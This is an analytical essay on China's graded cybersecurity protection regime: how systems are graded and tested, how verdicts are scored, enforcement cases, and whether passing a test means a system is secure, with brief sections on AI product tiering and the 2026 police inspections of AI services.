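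Financial rules rely more on general duties. In July 2026 the central bank and three other financial regulators published draft rules for the whole sector. *统一底线与协同监管* (段, 权 and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at the firm Han Kun, explains that institutions would have to set protection grades "reasonably", file them, test on schedule and repair what the tests find. A regulator could challenge a grade as unreasonable but would have no number to compare it with. The draft adds few penalties of its own and relies on existing laws. The lawyers warn that one failure could bring in several regulators at once, which would raise $p$ and $F$ for a bank. Rules from 2016 required peer-to-peer lending platforms, which matched small savers with borrowers online, to grade, file and test their systems, but did not name a level.

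The securities industry has gone furthest in replacing adjectives with counts, though in a separate classification used alongside protection grades. Its table of system classes puts a broker's real-time trading system in Class 3 if it averaged between 100,000 and 1 million active users a day over the last 20 trading days, and in Class 4 above that. Honest brokers with the same records will therefore choose the same class. But a broker with 120,000 users could split them between two apps with 60,000 users each, and both would fall into Class 2. The table also gives more weight to harm to investors than the national matrix gives to harm to individuals, since particularly serious harm to investors leads to Class 3, while the matrix stops at Level 2 for individuals.

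Scores can look more objective than they are. The industry ministry has a separate scheme for manufacturers that connect their plants to the internet, with three levels, of which Level 3 is the highest. Under the ministry's trial guide, a firm scores itself out of 100 and belongs at Level 3 from 80 points and at Level 2 from 60. Consider a large steel company that makes fairly heavy use of connected equipment and expects a fairly large impact from an incident. The guide gives a band of points for each factor:

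| Factor | Maximum | Points the steel company may choose |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity impact of its industry | 20 | 18–20 |
| Size of the firm | 20 | 18–20 |
| Use of the industrial internet | 30 | 15–25 |
| Impact of an incident | 30 | 20–25 |
| Total | 100 | 71–90 |

The company can describe itself honestly in every row and still choose a total above or below the cut-off. It must assess its compliance and risks every year at Level 3, but only every two years at Level 2. The guide sets some limits on this choice. Petrochemical firms with certain hazardous processes, chemicals or sites go straight to Level 3, and a company that runs several platforms takes the level of its highest-graded one. Local authorities also carry out spot checks each year to help firms grade accurately.

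A minimum grade for each type of system only works if the type is a good guide to the harm a system could cause. An education-sector guide written under the 2008 grading standard recommends a grade for each type of system, based on its purpose and who runs it, from the ministry down to county offices and from leading universities down to schools. A county office's system that held the records of every pupil in a province would need a higher grade than the office's place in the hierarchy implies.

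### "Level 3" as a badge

In July 2026 the website 中华网 (China.com) published a promotional article about Wukong Research, an AI tool that helps academics read and write papers. Its developer had obtained a Level 3 police filing certificate. The article presented the certificate as official recognition of the system's security and described Level 3 as an authoritative endorsement of an organisation's ability to protect important systems. Further down, it mentioned that the system had yet to undergo the grade test.

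Like any filing certificate, Wukong Research's showed only that the police had accepted the grade, not that the grade was right. The article justified Level 3 by the users' research ideas and unpublished manuscripts, but harm to the users alone, however severe, cannot take a system above Level 2. The grade would be defensible if a leak could seriously harm the public interest, for example by exposing the work of a large part of a research field, or if some of the research bore on national security. The article does not give the number of users. Wukong Research clearly used its grade as marketing, but it is uncertain whether it over-graded its system.

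Peer-to-peer lenders also advertised their Level 3 certificates before regulators closed the industry around 2020. Savers could easily take a certificate to mean that their money was safe, though it concerned the platform's computers, not whether borrowers would repay. It is unknown how many lenders chose Level 3 for its advertising value, and many may have belonged there anyway because they handled so many people's savings and identity documents.

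The security label for cameras is better suited to advertising than a protection grade is. It is voluntary, and its one to three stars rate how good the protection is. Buyers can scan a code on the label to see the test report, and an outside laboratory must try to break into any three-star product. If Chinese consumers come to understand the stars, companies may have less reason to advertise a protection grade, but the label so far covers only a narrow range of consumer devices.

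### The 2025 refiling

The police ministry launched its 2025 round of refiling with Notice No. 1001 in March. On 27 April it issued Notice No. 1846, which answers 24 questions about the first notice. According to 绿盟科技, the answers cover which police office handles a filing, how long a certificate lasts, how to complete the new questionnaire on data, and which systems belong at Level 5.

The police ministry had organised something similar once before, in 2007, when it and three other bodies issued a notice giving operators from July to October to grade the country's important systems, including those of banks, railways, customs and power companies. Most operators were grading for the first time then, but in 2025 many were revising grades they had held for years. A system could have gained millions of users or gone out of service in that time.

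The data questionnaire could expose under-grading that a grading report would hide. If an operator files a customer database at Level 2 and then reports that it holds sensitive records on 5 million people, a police officer can see that the two are hard to reconcile. The operator fills in the questionnaire too, but to keep a low grade it has to make the two documents agree.

The refiling shows that the ministry no longer trusted the old filings to be current, but not whether grades had been too low or too high. The ministry appears not to have published how many grades rose or fell, and the national rate of misgrading in either direction is unknown. Counting the cases that police correct would not give that rate, because police choose which systems to check. A fair estimate would need a random sample that included Level 1 systems, regraded by experts who hadn't seen the original grades.

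### The first Level 5 system

The administrative measures have included Level 5 since 2007, but the first Level 5 filing certificate came in January 2026, more than 18 years later. In a country of 1.4 billion people, a breach of at least one civilian system could probably have done particularly serious damage to national security during that time, so some operators may have stopped at Level 4 when the rules implied Level 5.

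There are other explanations. Many of the strongest candidates probably handle state secrets and are therefore excluded. The national Basic Requirements spell out controls for Levels 1 to 4 but omit those for Level 5, so an operator that chose Level 5 would not have known from the public standard what to build. The ministry explained in Notice No. 1846 what Level 5 covers and how, and how often, to test such systems. The first certificate followed nine months later, which is consistent with the procedure not having been ready earlier.

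Operators also had a reason to hesitate before choosing Level 5. According to 绿盟科技, the 2025 notices make Level 5 an important factor in deciding what counts as critical information infrastructure, although the ministry added that the two are not equivalent. Critical infrastructure status brings extra duties and, since 2026, a much higher maximum fine. This motive was probably weak for the most obvious candidates, such as national power or payment systems, because the sector authorities could list those systems whatever grade their operators chose.

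The Global Times report by 马 does not name the system or its operator, so outsiders cannot compare the grade with the matrix. The certificate is good evidence that Level 5 is now in use, but it is little help in estimating how many Level 4 systems should be graded Level 5.

### Designing an AI product to a tier

The same incentives are starting to appear in AI. In July 2026 the national cybersecurity standards committee published a draft standard that would sort AI applications into five levels by the likelihood and severity of harm. China Briefing, a business guide from the consultancy Dezan Shira, advises companies to design their products, the scope of deployment and human oversight "around a target tier", because lowering the grade of a product already in use will cost far more. It also predicts that state-owned enterprises will ask for conformity with the standard in tenders before the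 law requires it. The consultancy sells such advice, and its guide forecasts what will be profitable without documenting what companies have done.

Graded schemes are often meant to make companies design their products to fit a particular tier. Suppose a company is building a tool that suggests drug doses. The tool could write prescriptions directly into a hospital's system, or it could show a suggestion that a doctor has to check and enter by hand. If the company chooses the second version because it falls in a lower tier, fewer patients will get a wrong dose, and the regulator will have influenced the design without banning anything.

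It becomes evasion when the company changes the description without reducing the danger. The same company could keep automatic prescriptions and add a pharmacist who approves each one. At 400 approvals an hour, the pharmacist would have nine seconds for each, so there would be little oversight beyond what the grading report described. Or the company could sell one product through ten subsidiaries, so that each appears to serve only a few hospitals, even though a fault in the shared model would affect all the hospitals on the same day.

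A good way to test whether a design change justifies a lower grade is to compare the worst plausible failure before and after the change, and ask whether fewer people would suffer or the failure has become less likely. Which of these counts depends on the scheme. Under the draft AI standard, genuine human oversight could lower a product's tier because likelihood matters. A protection grade ignores likelihood, so oversight would not lower it, but deleting patient records after 30 days might, because an intruder would find less to steal.

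Timing makes some cases harder to judge. A company might launch an agent that can only read a hospital's records, obtain a low grade, and a month later give the agent permission to change them. The low grade was correct if the company had no such plan at the time, but if the new permission was already scheduled, the company obtained a grade for a product it never meant to keep selling.

Developers of frontier models could design models to stay below a capability threshold in the same way. If a developer removes material on dangerous viruses from the training data and the resulting model cannot help anyone make one, the developer has done what the threshold was meant to encourage. But if the developer trains the model to refuse such requests and measures only the refusals, the model may still have the knowledge and share it once somebody gets around the refusals. Thresholds based on training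 compute, the amount of calculation used to build a model, are easier to design around because they can miss capable models.

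## What a grade test checks and how the verdict is reached

The grade test is unlikely to correct under-grading, because testers measure the system against the controls for the grade it already has. At Level 1, for example, the test item on grading requires testers to check only whether a document states the grade and explains how and why the operator chose it. A hospital that wrongly puts its patient records at Level 2 can therefore pass a Level 2 test without hiding anything from the testers.

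The national standard for grade tests, GB/T 28448-2019, contains the test items for Levels 1 to 4 and the rules for reaching a verdict. It omits Level 5, which has its own special requirements. A companion standard, GB/T 28449-2018, sets out the test procedure.

### How often operators must test

The 2007 administrative measures require a test at least once a year at Level 3 and at least every six months at Level 4. At Level 5, the interval depends on the system's special security needs. The 2020 Guiding Opinions call for a yearly test, which is half as often as the 2007 measures require at Level 4.

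Neither text sets an interval for Level 2. Under the Basic Requirements, Level 2 operators must test "regularly", which many take to mean every two years. Operators should also commission a test after a major change to the system or a change in its grade.

### The four stages

In the preparation stage of testing the tertiary hospital's Level 3 system for bookings and patient records, the testing body signs a contract with the hospital, collects network diagrams, equipment lists and earlier reports, and works out how patient data move through the system. In the planning stage, it chooses which machines, documents and people to examine, decides where on the network to connect its tools, and writes instructions for each test item.

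The hospital then authorises the on-site work in writing and agrees with the testers when to run the scans, because a badly timed scan could slow down the hospital's work. Hospital staff then confirm the recorded findings. In the last stage, the testers mark each item, consider the remaining weaknesses as a whole, and write a report with a verdict.

Testers gather evidence in three ways. They interview the people who run the system. They examine documents, logs, configuration settings and equipment. They also run technical tests, making a device or program do something and comparing the result with what should have happened. For big-data platforms, one test in an annex to GB/T 28448-2019 is to switch off a single storage or computing node and see whether the service keeps running.

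Some items need much less evidence than others. For the Level 1 item on acceptance testing, the tester asks the person in charge of building the system whether it had a security test before acceptance, and a "yes" is enough to pass. For the Level 1 item on backups, the tester checks that the hospital makes backups according to its policy, that the policy and its settings are sensible, that the results match the policy, and that recent attempts to restore the data worked.

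### From a control to a test item

The Basic Requirements divide a control such as identity authentication into several requirements, and each requirement becomes one test item. Each item has a code, a list of things to examine, a set of checks and a marking rule. At Level 1, the first item on authentication has four checks: whether users must prove who they are when they log in, whether each user has a unique identity, whether any account has an empty password, and whether passwords are complex and regularly changed.

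The tester marks each item "conforms", "partly conforms" or "does not conform". Under the national standard, an item that fails some of its checks "does not conform or partly conforms", with no rule for choosing between the two. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (2021) settled this in its version for brokers and exchanges, *Testing and evaluation requirement for classified protection of cybersecurity of securities and futures industry*. An item conforms if it passes every check, does not conform if it fails every check, and otherwise partly conforms. This rule is clear but coarse, since a system that passes one check out of four gets the same mark as one that passes three. The securities version also fixes a probable misprint. In the national text, the first authentication item passes if checks 1 and 4 succeed, so a system with an empty password could pass. The securities version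 requires all four.

Higher grades have more items and deeper testing. The table counts only the general items. Cloud, mobile, Internet of Things and industrial systems have extra ones.

| Grade | General items | Interviews and examinations | What testers sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 55 | Brief | A few objects of a few kinds |
| Level 2 | 135 | Adequate | More objects of more kinds |
| Level 3 | 211 | Fairly thorough | Some objects of nearly every kind |
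| Level 4 | 228 | Thorough | Some objects of every kind |

A Level 4 test has only 17 more general items than a Level 3 test, so much of the difference between them is depth. Testers ask general questions in a brief interview and add many difficult and exploratory ones in a thorough interview. A brief examination may be a short checklist review, while a thorough one covers the system's detailed design and implementation. Technical tests range from checking that a function works to penetration testing, in which testers try to break in.

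Even at Level 4, testers sample the machines. Suppose that the hospital has 200 servers, two of which still have the manufacturer's password, and that the testers look at 20 chosen at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the two is

$$1 - \frac{180 \times 179}{200 \times 199} \approx 19\%$$

A network scan could improve those odds. Testers also favour important and widely shared equipment rather than choosing at random, so they are more likely to examine the central database than a forgotten server, which may well have the old password.

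### Weighing the failures together

In the next step, testers check whether another control makes up for a failed item. For example, strong access control may compensate for weak authentication, or a barrier between two network zones may protect a machine inside one of them. If the weakness leaves no gap in the system's overall protection, the testers adjust the item's result.

*A Cybersecurity MLPS Large Language Model with Multi-Path Retrieval Fusion* (Li, Qi et al., 2026) describes a typical case. Testers find that a Level 3 database server has no authentication policy of its own. Administrators reach it through a bastion host, a guarded gateway where they must enter a password and a code from a token. The standard requires two kinds of authentication, at least one of them cryptographic. (The English version of the case has "password-based" instead of "cryptographic", probably because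 the Chinese word *mima* can mean either.) The server fails the requirement on its own, but the gateway may make up for it if nobody can reach the server by another route, so a tester who did not look for other routes could easily give the wrong mark.

Testers estimate how likely an attacker is to exploit each remaining weakness and how much damage this would do to the system's information and service. Likelihood is not a factor in the grading, however.

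### High-risk findings

A system gets the lowest verdict if any remaining weakness exposes it to a high-level risk, whatever else it has passed. The testing industry's association, the Zhongguancun Information Security Evaluation Alliance (2019), drafted *High Risk Assessment Guidelines* to help testing bodies judge such weaknesses consistently, and issued a final version in 2020. For each weakness, the draft lists the systems it applies to, the conditions for rating it high-risk, any measures that could compensate for it, and advice on fixing it.

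At every grade, for example, testers may record a high-risk finding if a person can log in to a device, database or application with its original password, and the draft accepts no compensating measure. The marking rule for the corresponding item is less strict. At Level 1, the item passes if the operator has renamed the default account, deleted it or changed its password. An operator could therefore rename the account, keep its factory password and pass the item, but still have a high-risk finding.

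Another example is a missing off-site backup. The check applies from Level 3 to systems that must recover well from disasters, and the draft names health care, finance and social security. Testers may find a high risk if the operator has no off-site backup or has one that does not meet the needs of the business. Deciding whether a backup is good enough takes more judgement than trying a password. A nightly copy may be enough for an archive of old X-rays, but a hospital that lost a day of medication records could harm patients.

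Testers have considerable discretion when an operator has compensating measures in place. A flaw that lets an attacker send commands to the patient database through a web form would normally be a high-risk finding. Testers may lower the risk if a web application firewall blocks the attack, even though the flaw remains. Some conditions set numerical thresholds. A system needs high availability if it must work at least 99.9% of the time, which allows about 8.8 hours of downtime a year. If such a system is at Level 3 or above, testers may find a high risk when its core network equipment averages 80% of capacity or more at busy times, unless the operator has an emergency plan and follows it.

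The finding can also depend on the system's cloud provider. The draft rates it a high risk for a Level 3 system with high availability needs to run on a cloud platform that has not passed its own grade test. The alliance warns that its list cannot cover every case, so testers must judge unlisted weaknesses themselves.

### The score before 2025

Until 2025, the report gave a score out of 100. Under the 2021 edition of the police ministry's report template, the score $M$ was the sum of a technical part and a management part:

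$$M = V_t + V_m$$

$$V_t = \max\left(0,\; 100y - S\sum_{k=1}^{t} f(\omega_k)(1-x_k)\right)$$

$$V_m = \max\left(0,\; 100(1-y) - S\sum_{k=1}^{m} f(\omega_k)(1-x_k)\right)$$

Here $t$ and $m$ are the numbers of technical and management items that apply, $n$ is their total, and $S = 100/n$ is each item's equal share of the 100 points. The mark $x_k$ is 1 if item $k$ conforms, 0.5 if it partly conforms and 0 if it does not. The weight $f(\omega_k)$ is 1 for an ordinary item, 2 for an important one and 3 for a critical one. The coefficient $y$, normally 0.5, divides the 100 points between the technical and management parts.

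The system therefore started with 100 points and lost points for each shortfall. The coefficient $y$ did not affect the score unless one part fell to zero, because the two parts' starting amounts always added up to 100.

| Verdict | Score | Risks allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 90 or more | No medium or high risk |
| Good | 80 or more | No high risk |
| Medium | 70 or more | No high risk |
| Poor | Below 70, or any score with a high risk | Any |

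The ministry raised the pass mark from 60 to 70 in 2019. Even before the 2025 reform, a system with a high risk failed regardless of its score.

### Three verdicts since 2025

According to 绿盟科技, the ministry's 2025 changes replaced the score out of 100 with three verdicts: "conforms", "basically conforms" and "does not conform". The new template also includes more detailed penetration testing, updated standards for assessing risk, diagrams of the security zones inside the system, and an annex on major hidden dangers and their repair.

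GB/T 28448-2019 already had the three verdicts, while the report template used its own four bands. Under the standard, a system "conforms" only if testers find no security problems and it scores 100. It "basically conforms" if it has problems but no high risk, and its score reaches a threshold. It "does not conform" if it has a high risk, or if medium and low risks make up too large a share. The standard gives no figure for either threshold, so the ministry has to set the dividing line in its template or notices.

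绿盟科技 thinks the annex shows that the ministry wants operators to move from meeting a compliance target to "dynamic protection". The company sells security products and services, so it would gain if operators treated compliance as continuous work. Still, the annex does direct attention to repairs. Testers commonly give the operator a list of defects, wait for the repairs and test again before they finish the report. A hospital can change a default password in five minutes and get a better verdict. A separate record of dangers and repairs lets the police see that the problem existed, even when the final score is good.

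### The hospital's result under both systems

Suppose all 211 general items apply to the hospital, 96 technical and 115 on management. Each item's share is $100/211$, or about 0.474 points. The testers find that 35 items fall short. The weights below are illustrative, and the last column shows the weight multiplied by the missing fraction of the mark.

| Shortfall | Part | Weight | Mark | Weighted loss |
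|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrators use only a password, on a closed and well-controlled network | Technical | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The hospital keeps audit logs but does not back them all up | Technical | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The computer room's visitor records have gaps | Technical | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Staff did not rehearse the emergency plan this year | Management | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Training records are incomplete | Management | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
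| 16 other ordinary items are only partly met | Technical | 1 each | 0.5 each | 8 |
| 14 other ordinary items are only partly met | Management | 1 each | 0.5 each | 7 |

The weighted losses add up to 22, which gives

$$M = 100 - 22 \times \frac{100}{211} \approx 89.6$$

The password-only login is a serious shortfall, but under the draft guideline the closed network can keep it from counting as a high risk. If the testers find no high risk elsewhere, the verdict is "good" under the old system and "basically conforms" under the new one.

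Now suppose they also discover that the database's built-in administrator account still has its original name and password. This was one of the items the hospital had passed. If it is a critical item, the weighted loss rises by 3, and the score becomes

$$M = 100 - 25 \times \frac{100}{211} \approx 88.2$$

The score falls by only 1.4 points, but the verdict drops from "good" to "poor" on the old scale and from "basically conforms" to "does not conform" on the new one. Anyone who saw only the score would think the hospital was nearly as safe as before, even though an intruder on its network might open half a million patient records with a password from the manufacturer's manual.

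### What a single result leaves out

The old score let many small passes make up for a few serious failures. With 211 items, a system could fail 21 critical items completely and still score 70.1. The override would stop it from passing only if the testers judged at least one of those failures to be a high risk. The cut-off also gave small judgements a large effect. An operator scoring 69.5 could pass if the testers changed one critical item from "does not conform" to "partly conforms", which added 0.7 points. Under the securities rule, one successful check out of several would justify the better mark.

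The three verdicts remove the false precision of a score, but they also hide useful differences. Two hospitals that would have scored 72 and 89 can now both "basically conform". A hospital that spends a year closing 20 gaps may get the same verdict as before, and an insurer choosing between two clinics with the same verdict cannot tell from it which has more left to fix. The full report still lists the shortfalls, but many customers see only the verdict.

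The decision about what counts as a high risk already settled the worst cases, and it also matters more under the 2025 system because there is no longer a score beside it. Two careful testers could disagree about whether a gateway or a firewall compensates for a weakness, and one would fail a system that the other passed. 绿盟科技 reports that the ministry's April 2025 answers address this decision, including the basis for judging a high risk.

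A report could avoid much of the loss by giving the verdict and the number of unmet items at each weight. Before the default password was discovered, the hospital's entry would have been "basically conforms, with one critical and one important item unmet, and 33 items partly met". This is nearly as short as a score, and a buyer could see from it that a serious weakness remained.

### Language models as test assistants

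The tests depend on people interpreting hundreds of clauses, and some of the regime's own experts think this works badly. Li and colleagues argue that manual interpretation and rule-based checking tools make testing expensive, slow and inconsistent, and give operators little support between tests. The lead author works at the police ministry's Third Research Institute, which helped to draft the national test standard, though four of the seven researchers are not at the ministry.

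Their solution is a system that looks up the rules before a language model answers. A small model first classifies the question as being about a fact in the standards or about a particular situation. A second model rewrites the question in the vocabulary of the standards. The software then searches a library of 39 laws, standards and guides in three ways: by exact terms, by section headings, and by protection level and clause. It merges and ranks the results, giving priority to national standards, and the second model writes an answer that cites the clauses.

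The system got higher overall scores than the models the team compared it with on ten typical questions, but that is too few to establish how reliable it would be across 211 items. Most of the questions ask the model to recall or explain the rules, such as what a Level 3 system needs in its audit logs. The bastion host case is one of the few that call for judgement, and its question already contains the evidence. A person had to discover that the database had no authentication policy and ask the administrators how they logged in. The team also acknowledges that if one of the searches starts with the wrong documents, its later steps can do little to correct the mistake.

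The system could still help testers find the right clause and explain marks consistently. A more informative trial would give the same on-site records to the model and several testing teams, then compare their marks and the weaknesses they rated as high risks.

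## Whether passing the test means a system is secure

Better tools might bring testing teams closer to agreement, but even a unanimous verdict would describe the system only as the teams found it. A system complies if the controls required at its grade are present on the day of the test, but to be secure it must withstand attack over time, including attacks nobody had thought of when it was tested.

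The American retailer Target passed a security assessment but was not secure. In September 2013, assessors certified that it met the security standard that card companies impose on businesses taking card payments. Between late November and mid-December, intruders who had stolen a contractor's login copied about 40 million card numbers. Target's monitoring software raised alarms during the theft, but its employees did not act on them, according to a 2014 report by the staff of a US Senate committee.

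A clinic could be secure without being compliant. Suppose it installs software updates within a day, keeps backups offline, practises restoring them every month and allows no outside connections. An intruder would have a hard time getting in, but the clinic would still be breaking the law if it had never written down its security rules or filed its Level 2 system with the police.

### Between one test and the next

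Suppose serious new flaws appear in a hospital's software at random, on average $\lambda$ times a year, and the hospital takes an average of $w$ years to fix each one. The chance that at least one is open on any given day is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda w}$$

A hospital that faces four new flaws a year and takes 30 days to fix each has about a 28% chance of having at least one unfixed on a given day. For a hospital that takes five days, the chance is about 5%. Both may still get the same verdict, because they know when the testers are coming and can install missing updates beforehand. A check for missing updates on the day of the test would not reveal the difference, but testers could see it by comparing the date of each repair with the date the flaw became public.

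### What the enforcement cases show

The largest collection of Chinese cases comes from Qi'anxin, a company that sells security products. For *网络安全行政执法案例* (2020), its research centre worked with the security news site Anquan Neican, which had gathered 1,026 police enforcement cases that the press reported between January 2019 and May 2020. The researchers picked 100 "typical" cases to analyse but gave no rule for what counted as typical.

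The percentages are presented as shares of all 1,026 cases, but every one matches a whole number of cases out of 101. For example, 62.4% is 63 cases, 19.8% is 20 and 15.8% is 16. That would be very unlikely if the base were 1,026, so the figures almost certainly describe the 101 selected cases.

Those three percentages are the shares Qi'anxin attributes to lapses in building, running and maintaining systems, to crimes by the organisations themselves, and to outside intrusion. The categories are hard to separate because the same incident can involve both neglected defences and an intruder. This was true of a government website that hackers redirected to a gambling platform, which counts as a lapse, and of a hospital that ransomware brought to a standstill, which counts as an outside intrusion.

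The researchers give no total for graded protection failures, but in at least 18 of the case summaries, the operator had neglected graded protection or the police ordered it to carry out its duties under the regime. In one, hackers altered the search page of a college library. The police blamed poor implementation of graded protection, among other things. They fined the college RMB 80,000 and the manager responsible RMB 10,000, and shut the page for six months. Police also acted in a case where the summary mentions no breach, warning ten power companies in September 2019 for failings that included not having started graded protection work.

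These cases cannot show how well the regime protects systems, because victims that neglected security were more likely to be included. After an intrusion, police often look for the intruder and also check whether the victim met its legal duties, a practice they call "one case, two investigations". When somebody stole more than 10,000 people's details from an investment adviser in April 2019, police found that the firm had no proper security rules, and it received a warning. Police would have had no reason to punish a victim with good records. The collection includes some unpunished victims, such as a car finance platform that lost the records of some 300,000 customers, but the summaries do not record whether they had complied.

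Even an unbiased count of hacked systems would need a comparison. Suppose that 80 of 100 hacked operators had neglected graded protection. If 80% of all operators neglect it, the neglect made no difference to their chances. If only 40% do, the operators that neglect it are six times as likely to suffer a successful attack:

$$\frac{80/40}{20/60} = 6$$

The collection has no information about operators that nobody hacked or punished, so it is consistent with either result.

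### Breaches after a pass

None of the summaries gives the victim's last grade test result, so the collection does not show whether any hacked system had passed. The American card industry has better-documented examples. The payment processor Heartland passed its yearly assessment in April 2008. Intruders had already broken into its corporate network, and within weeks they were collecting card numbers from the payment network. They took more than 100 million card numbers before the company found them.

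A Visa executive responded to such cases in 2009 by saying that no company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This is partly fair, since a company can let a control lapse after the assessment. But an investigator who knows there was a breach will search harder than an assessor did, and among hundreds of requirements at least one is nearly always unmet. Even the tertiary hospital that "basically conforms" had 35 shortfalls, and after a breach an investigator could point to any of them. If a breach is taken as proof that the victim wasn't compliant, no breach can count as evidence against the standard.

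The breaches at Target and Heartland show that passing the test does not guarantee security. They cannot be used to estimate how often systems that pass are breached, because companies that pass and avoid a breach do not make the news.

### Attack exercises

A better measure would be whether skilled attackers can break into tested systems. Since 2016, the Ministry of Public Security has organised national attack-and-defence exercises in which approved teams try to break into participating operators' live systems. The ministry does not appear to publish results that would let outsiders compare operators that had recently passed a grade test with those that had not.

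Operators that expect an exercise can put extra staff on night shifts or disconnect less important systems while it runs, so a good performance may not reflect their security in an ordinary week. A successful break-in is more informative because it happened while the defenders were paying attention.

In one case in Qi'anxin's collection, local cyber police found a serious flaw during an exercise, in the system behind a telecoms operator's account on the messaging app WeChat. An attacker could have used it to obtain customers' membership details, broadband orders and top-up records. A month later the operator had not dealt with the flaw, and the police gave it a warning and five days to do so. The case summary does not mention any grade test, but a yearly test is poorly suited to detecting that an operator is slow to act on a known danger.

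### Comparing breach rates

The Chinese police hold much of the data needed for a proper study, since they receive both grade test reports and security incident reports. They appear not to have published a comparison of the two.

The closest substitute is an American study, *Meaningful Healthcare Security* (Juhee Kwon and M. Eric Johnson, 2018). It compared hospitals that had declared that they met the first stage of federal requirements for electronic health records, which included a security risk analysis, with similar hospitals that had not. Hospitals that made the declaration had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but they did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose at first and later fell. The study found no link between the declaration and deliberate breaches by insiders.

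The early drop in outside breaches suggests that preparing for a requirement can do some good, and that the benefit then levels off. However, the hospitals declared their own compliance and received federal money for it, whereas in China outside testers assess Level 3 operators. Researchers see only the breaches that hospitals notice and report, so an initial rise in accidental breaches might mean that staff became more careless with a new system, or that the hospital became better at noticing mistakes.

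### What police inspectors do differently

The table compares the grade test with police inspection under the ministry's new rules, Order No. 176. The inspection details come from the ministry's consultation draft, so the final order may differ on some points.

| | Grade test | Police inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A testing body hired by the operator | Police, with outside technicians if needed |
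| What it examines | The controls required at the system's grade | Legal duties, including grading, filing, testing and repairs |
| How often at Level 3 | Once a year | One site visit a year, plus online checks and special campaigns |
| Notice | The operator agrees the dates | Police announce remote penetration tests; the draft requires no notice for ordinary scans |
| Outcome | A verdict and a report | Advice, a notice letter, an order to repair or a penalty |

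Officers can inspect a service online by browsing it, scanning it for known flaws and testing whether it blocks illegal content. At least two officers must take part in a site visit. They may enter machine rooms, question managers, copy records, check that protective measures are running, and look for ways to break in. The draft gives priority to services less than a year old and to operators that have had an incident within the past two years or a penalty for neglecting their duties.

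Inspectors can catch some things that testers miss. In June 2019, hackers defaced a test version of a company's membership points system. The company had built it before 2015 and left it unattended for years, but it was still reachable from the internet, with a weak password and a flaw that let outsiders run their own commands. A grade test of the company's main system might never have included this one, but a scan of everything the company had online could have found it, even if it wasn't in the company's inventory.

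Site visits can also uncover neglect before anyone exploits it. In 2019, the authorities found three high-risk weaknesses, two of them weak passwords, in a computer system at a body that runs a large tidal sluice. The sluice protects about 700 square kilometres, and the ministries responsible for police and water had listed the related systems as critical infrastructure. The operator had no proper internal security rules for running its network. The police warned it and ordered it to implement graded protection.

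Inspections can miss weaknesses. A remote scan covers only what is exposed to the internet, so it would miss a weak password on a hospital's internal database. Operators can prepare for an announced penetration test, and the draft does not allow remote penetration tests on critical infrastructure. Much of the draft's checklist covers whether the operator has carried out its duties, such as the grade test itself. An officer with many visits to make may only look at the test report, in which case the inspection adds little to the test.

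Weaknesses found in testing may also go unrepaired. In August 2018, police found a weak password on a government website and ordered a repair by a deadline. When they tested again afterwards, the password had not been fixed, and they issued a warning. Another public body had been ordered to repair its systems and implement graded protection but took no effective measures, and in March 2019 hackers attacked its central monitoring system. It was only after the attack that police fined it RMB 60,000, fined the person responsible RMB 20,000, and ordered it to shut down while it graded, filed, tested and repaired its systems. The draft of the new rules would add some pressure by requiring police to report major dangers in systems at Level 3 or above to the sector regulator and the cyberspace authorities.

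### The 2026 inspections of AI services

During 2026, local police inspected AI models and services that had registered with the cyberspace authorities. According to 每经网, the ministry's cybersecurity bureau said on 6 December that most operators were concentrating their protection on getting the model to "say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over the model's output and over where data went and how it was used.

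The bureau called filing for generative AI an entry procedure, "not proof of safety". That description applies equally to the police's own filing certificates.

The bureau said the most common kind of false compliance was buying security equipment without using it and announcing rules without following them. If a company cannot show that it carried out a rule, the rule will not help it in an inspection and may become evidence that its management failed. Some grade test items require less proof, and a manager's word can be enough to pass them. The difference mattered at Target, where an assessor could have confirmed that the monitoring software was installed and working even though the company ignored its alarms.

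The bureau wants inspections to check whether a company can trace where its data came from and explain how it uses the data, rather than whether it has a data policy. It also told AI companies to repair ordinary flaws during launch reviews and routine checks, and warned them not to use AI's special nature to hide neglect of basic security.

IT之家's *公安部网安局通报 2026 年 AI 大模型监督检查情况* (2026) reports figures that accompanied the statement. According to its headline, more than 60% of companies had problems with their training data, and according to an attached machine-written summary, more than 200 AI services had not implemented graded protection. 国家网信办's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice from the Cyberspace Administration, reports 1,245 generative AI services filed by 31 October and 955 applications registered because they call a filed model directly. If all 200 belonged to this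 group of 2,200, at least 9% of the group had not implemented graded protection. If the police inspected only some of the group, the rate among inspected services would be higher, and it might overstate the national rate if they chose services they suspected.

The 200 services are evidence that many operators ignore the regime, years after it became law. They are little help in judging whether a pass means a system is secure, because a service that has not implemented graded protection has probably not taken the test.

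### The case for a minimum standard

A defender of the regime could accept all of this and reply that its purpose is to improve the weakest systems. Many of the failures in Qi'anxin's cases were basic. The hospital that ransomware brought to a standstill in January 2019 had put its back-office systems and website on the same server, with no measures against attack and no backup of important data. Any competent test would have revealed that there was no backup, and a working backup could have let the hospital resume normal treatment much sooner.

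Some evidence from Britain supports the reply. The government's Cyber Essentials scheme certifies five basic types of control, and the government reports that organisations with those controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Selection probably explains part of the difference, since a company careful enough to seek a certificate may have been safer already, but the difference in carefulness would have to be very large to explain all of it.

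A minimum standard can be worthwhile even if passing the test is a poor guarantee of security. In an invented example, 30 of 100 hospitals have almost no defences and face a 20% chance of a serious breach each year, while the other 70 face a 3% chance. Suppose the regime cuts the risk at the weak hospitals to 8% and changes nothing elsewhere.

$$30 \times 0.20 + 70 \times 0.03 = 8.1 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 30 \times 0.08 + 70 \times 0.03 = 4.5$$

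Serious breaches fall by 44%, although four or five hospitals with a valid pass still suffer one every year.

The usual objection is that stronger operators will treat the minimum as a target and shift spending from security to paperwork. Some loss of security is likely, but in this example it would cancel the benefit only if the risk at the 70 stronger hospitals rose from 3% to about 8%.

A more serious problem for the defence is that the weakest operators are the most likely to escape the test. Operators that never grade their systems, or wrongly put them at Level 1, never have to hire a testing body. An intrusion or a police inspection exposed the hospital hit by ransomware, the abandoned points system and the 200 AI services. Enforcing the minimum therefore depends on the police finding operators outside the regime and returning to check that they have made repairs.

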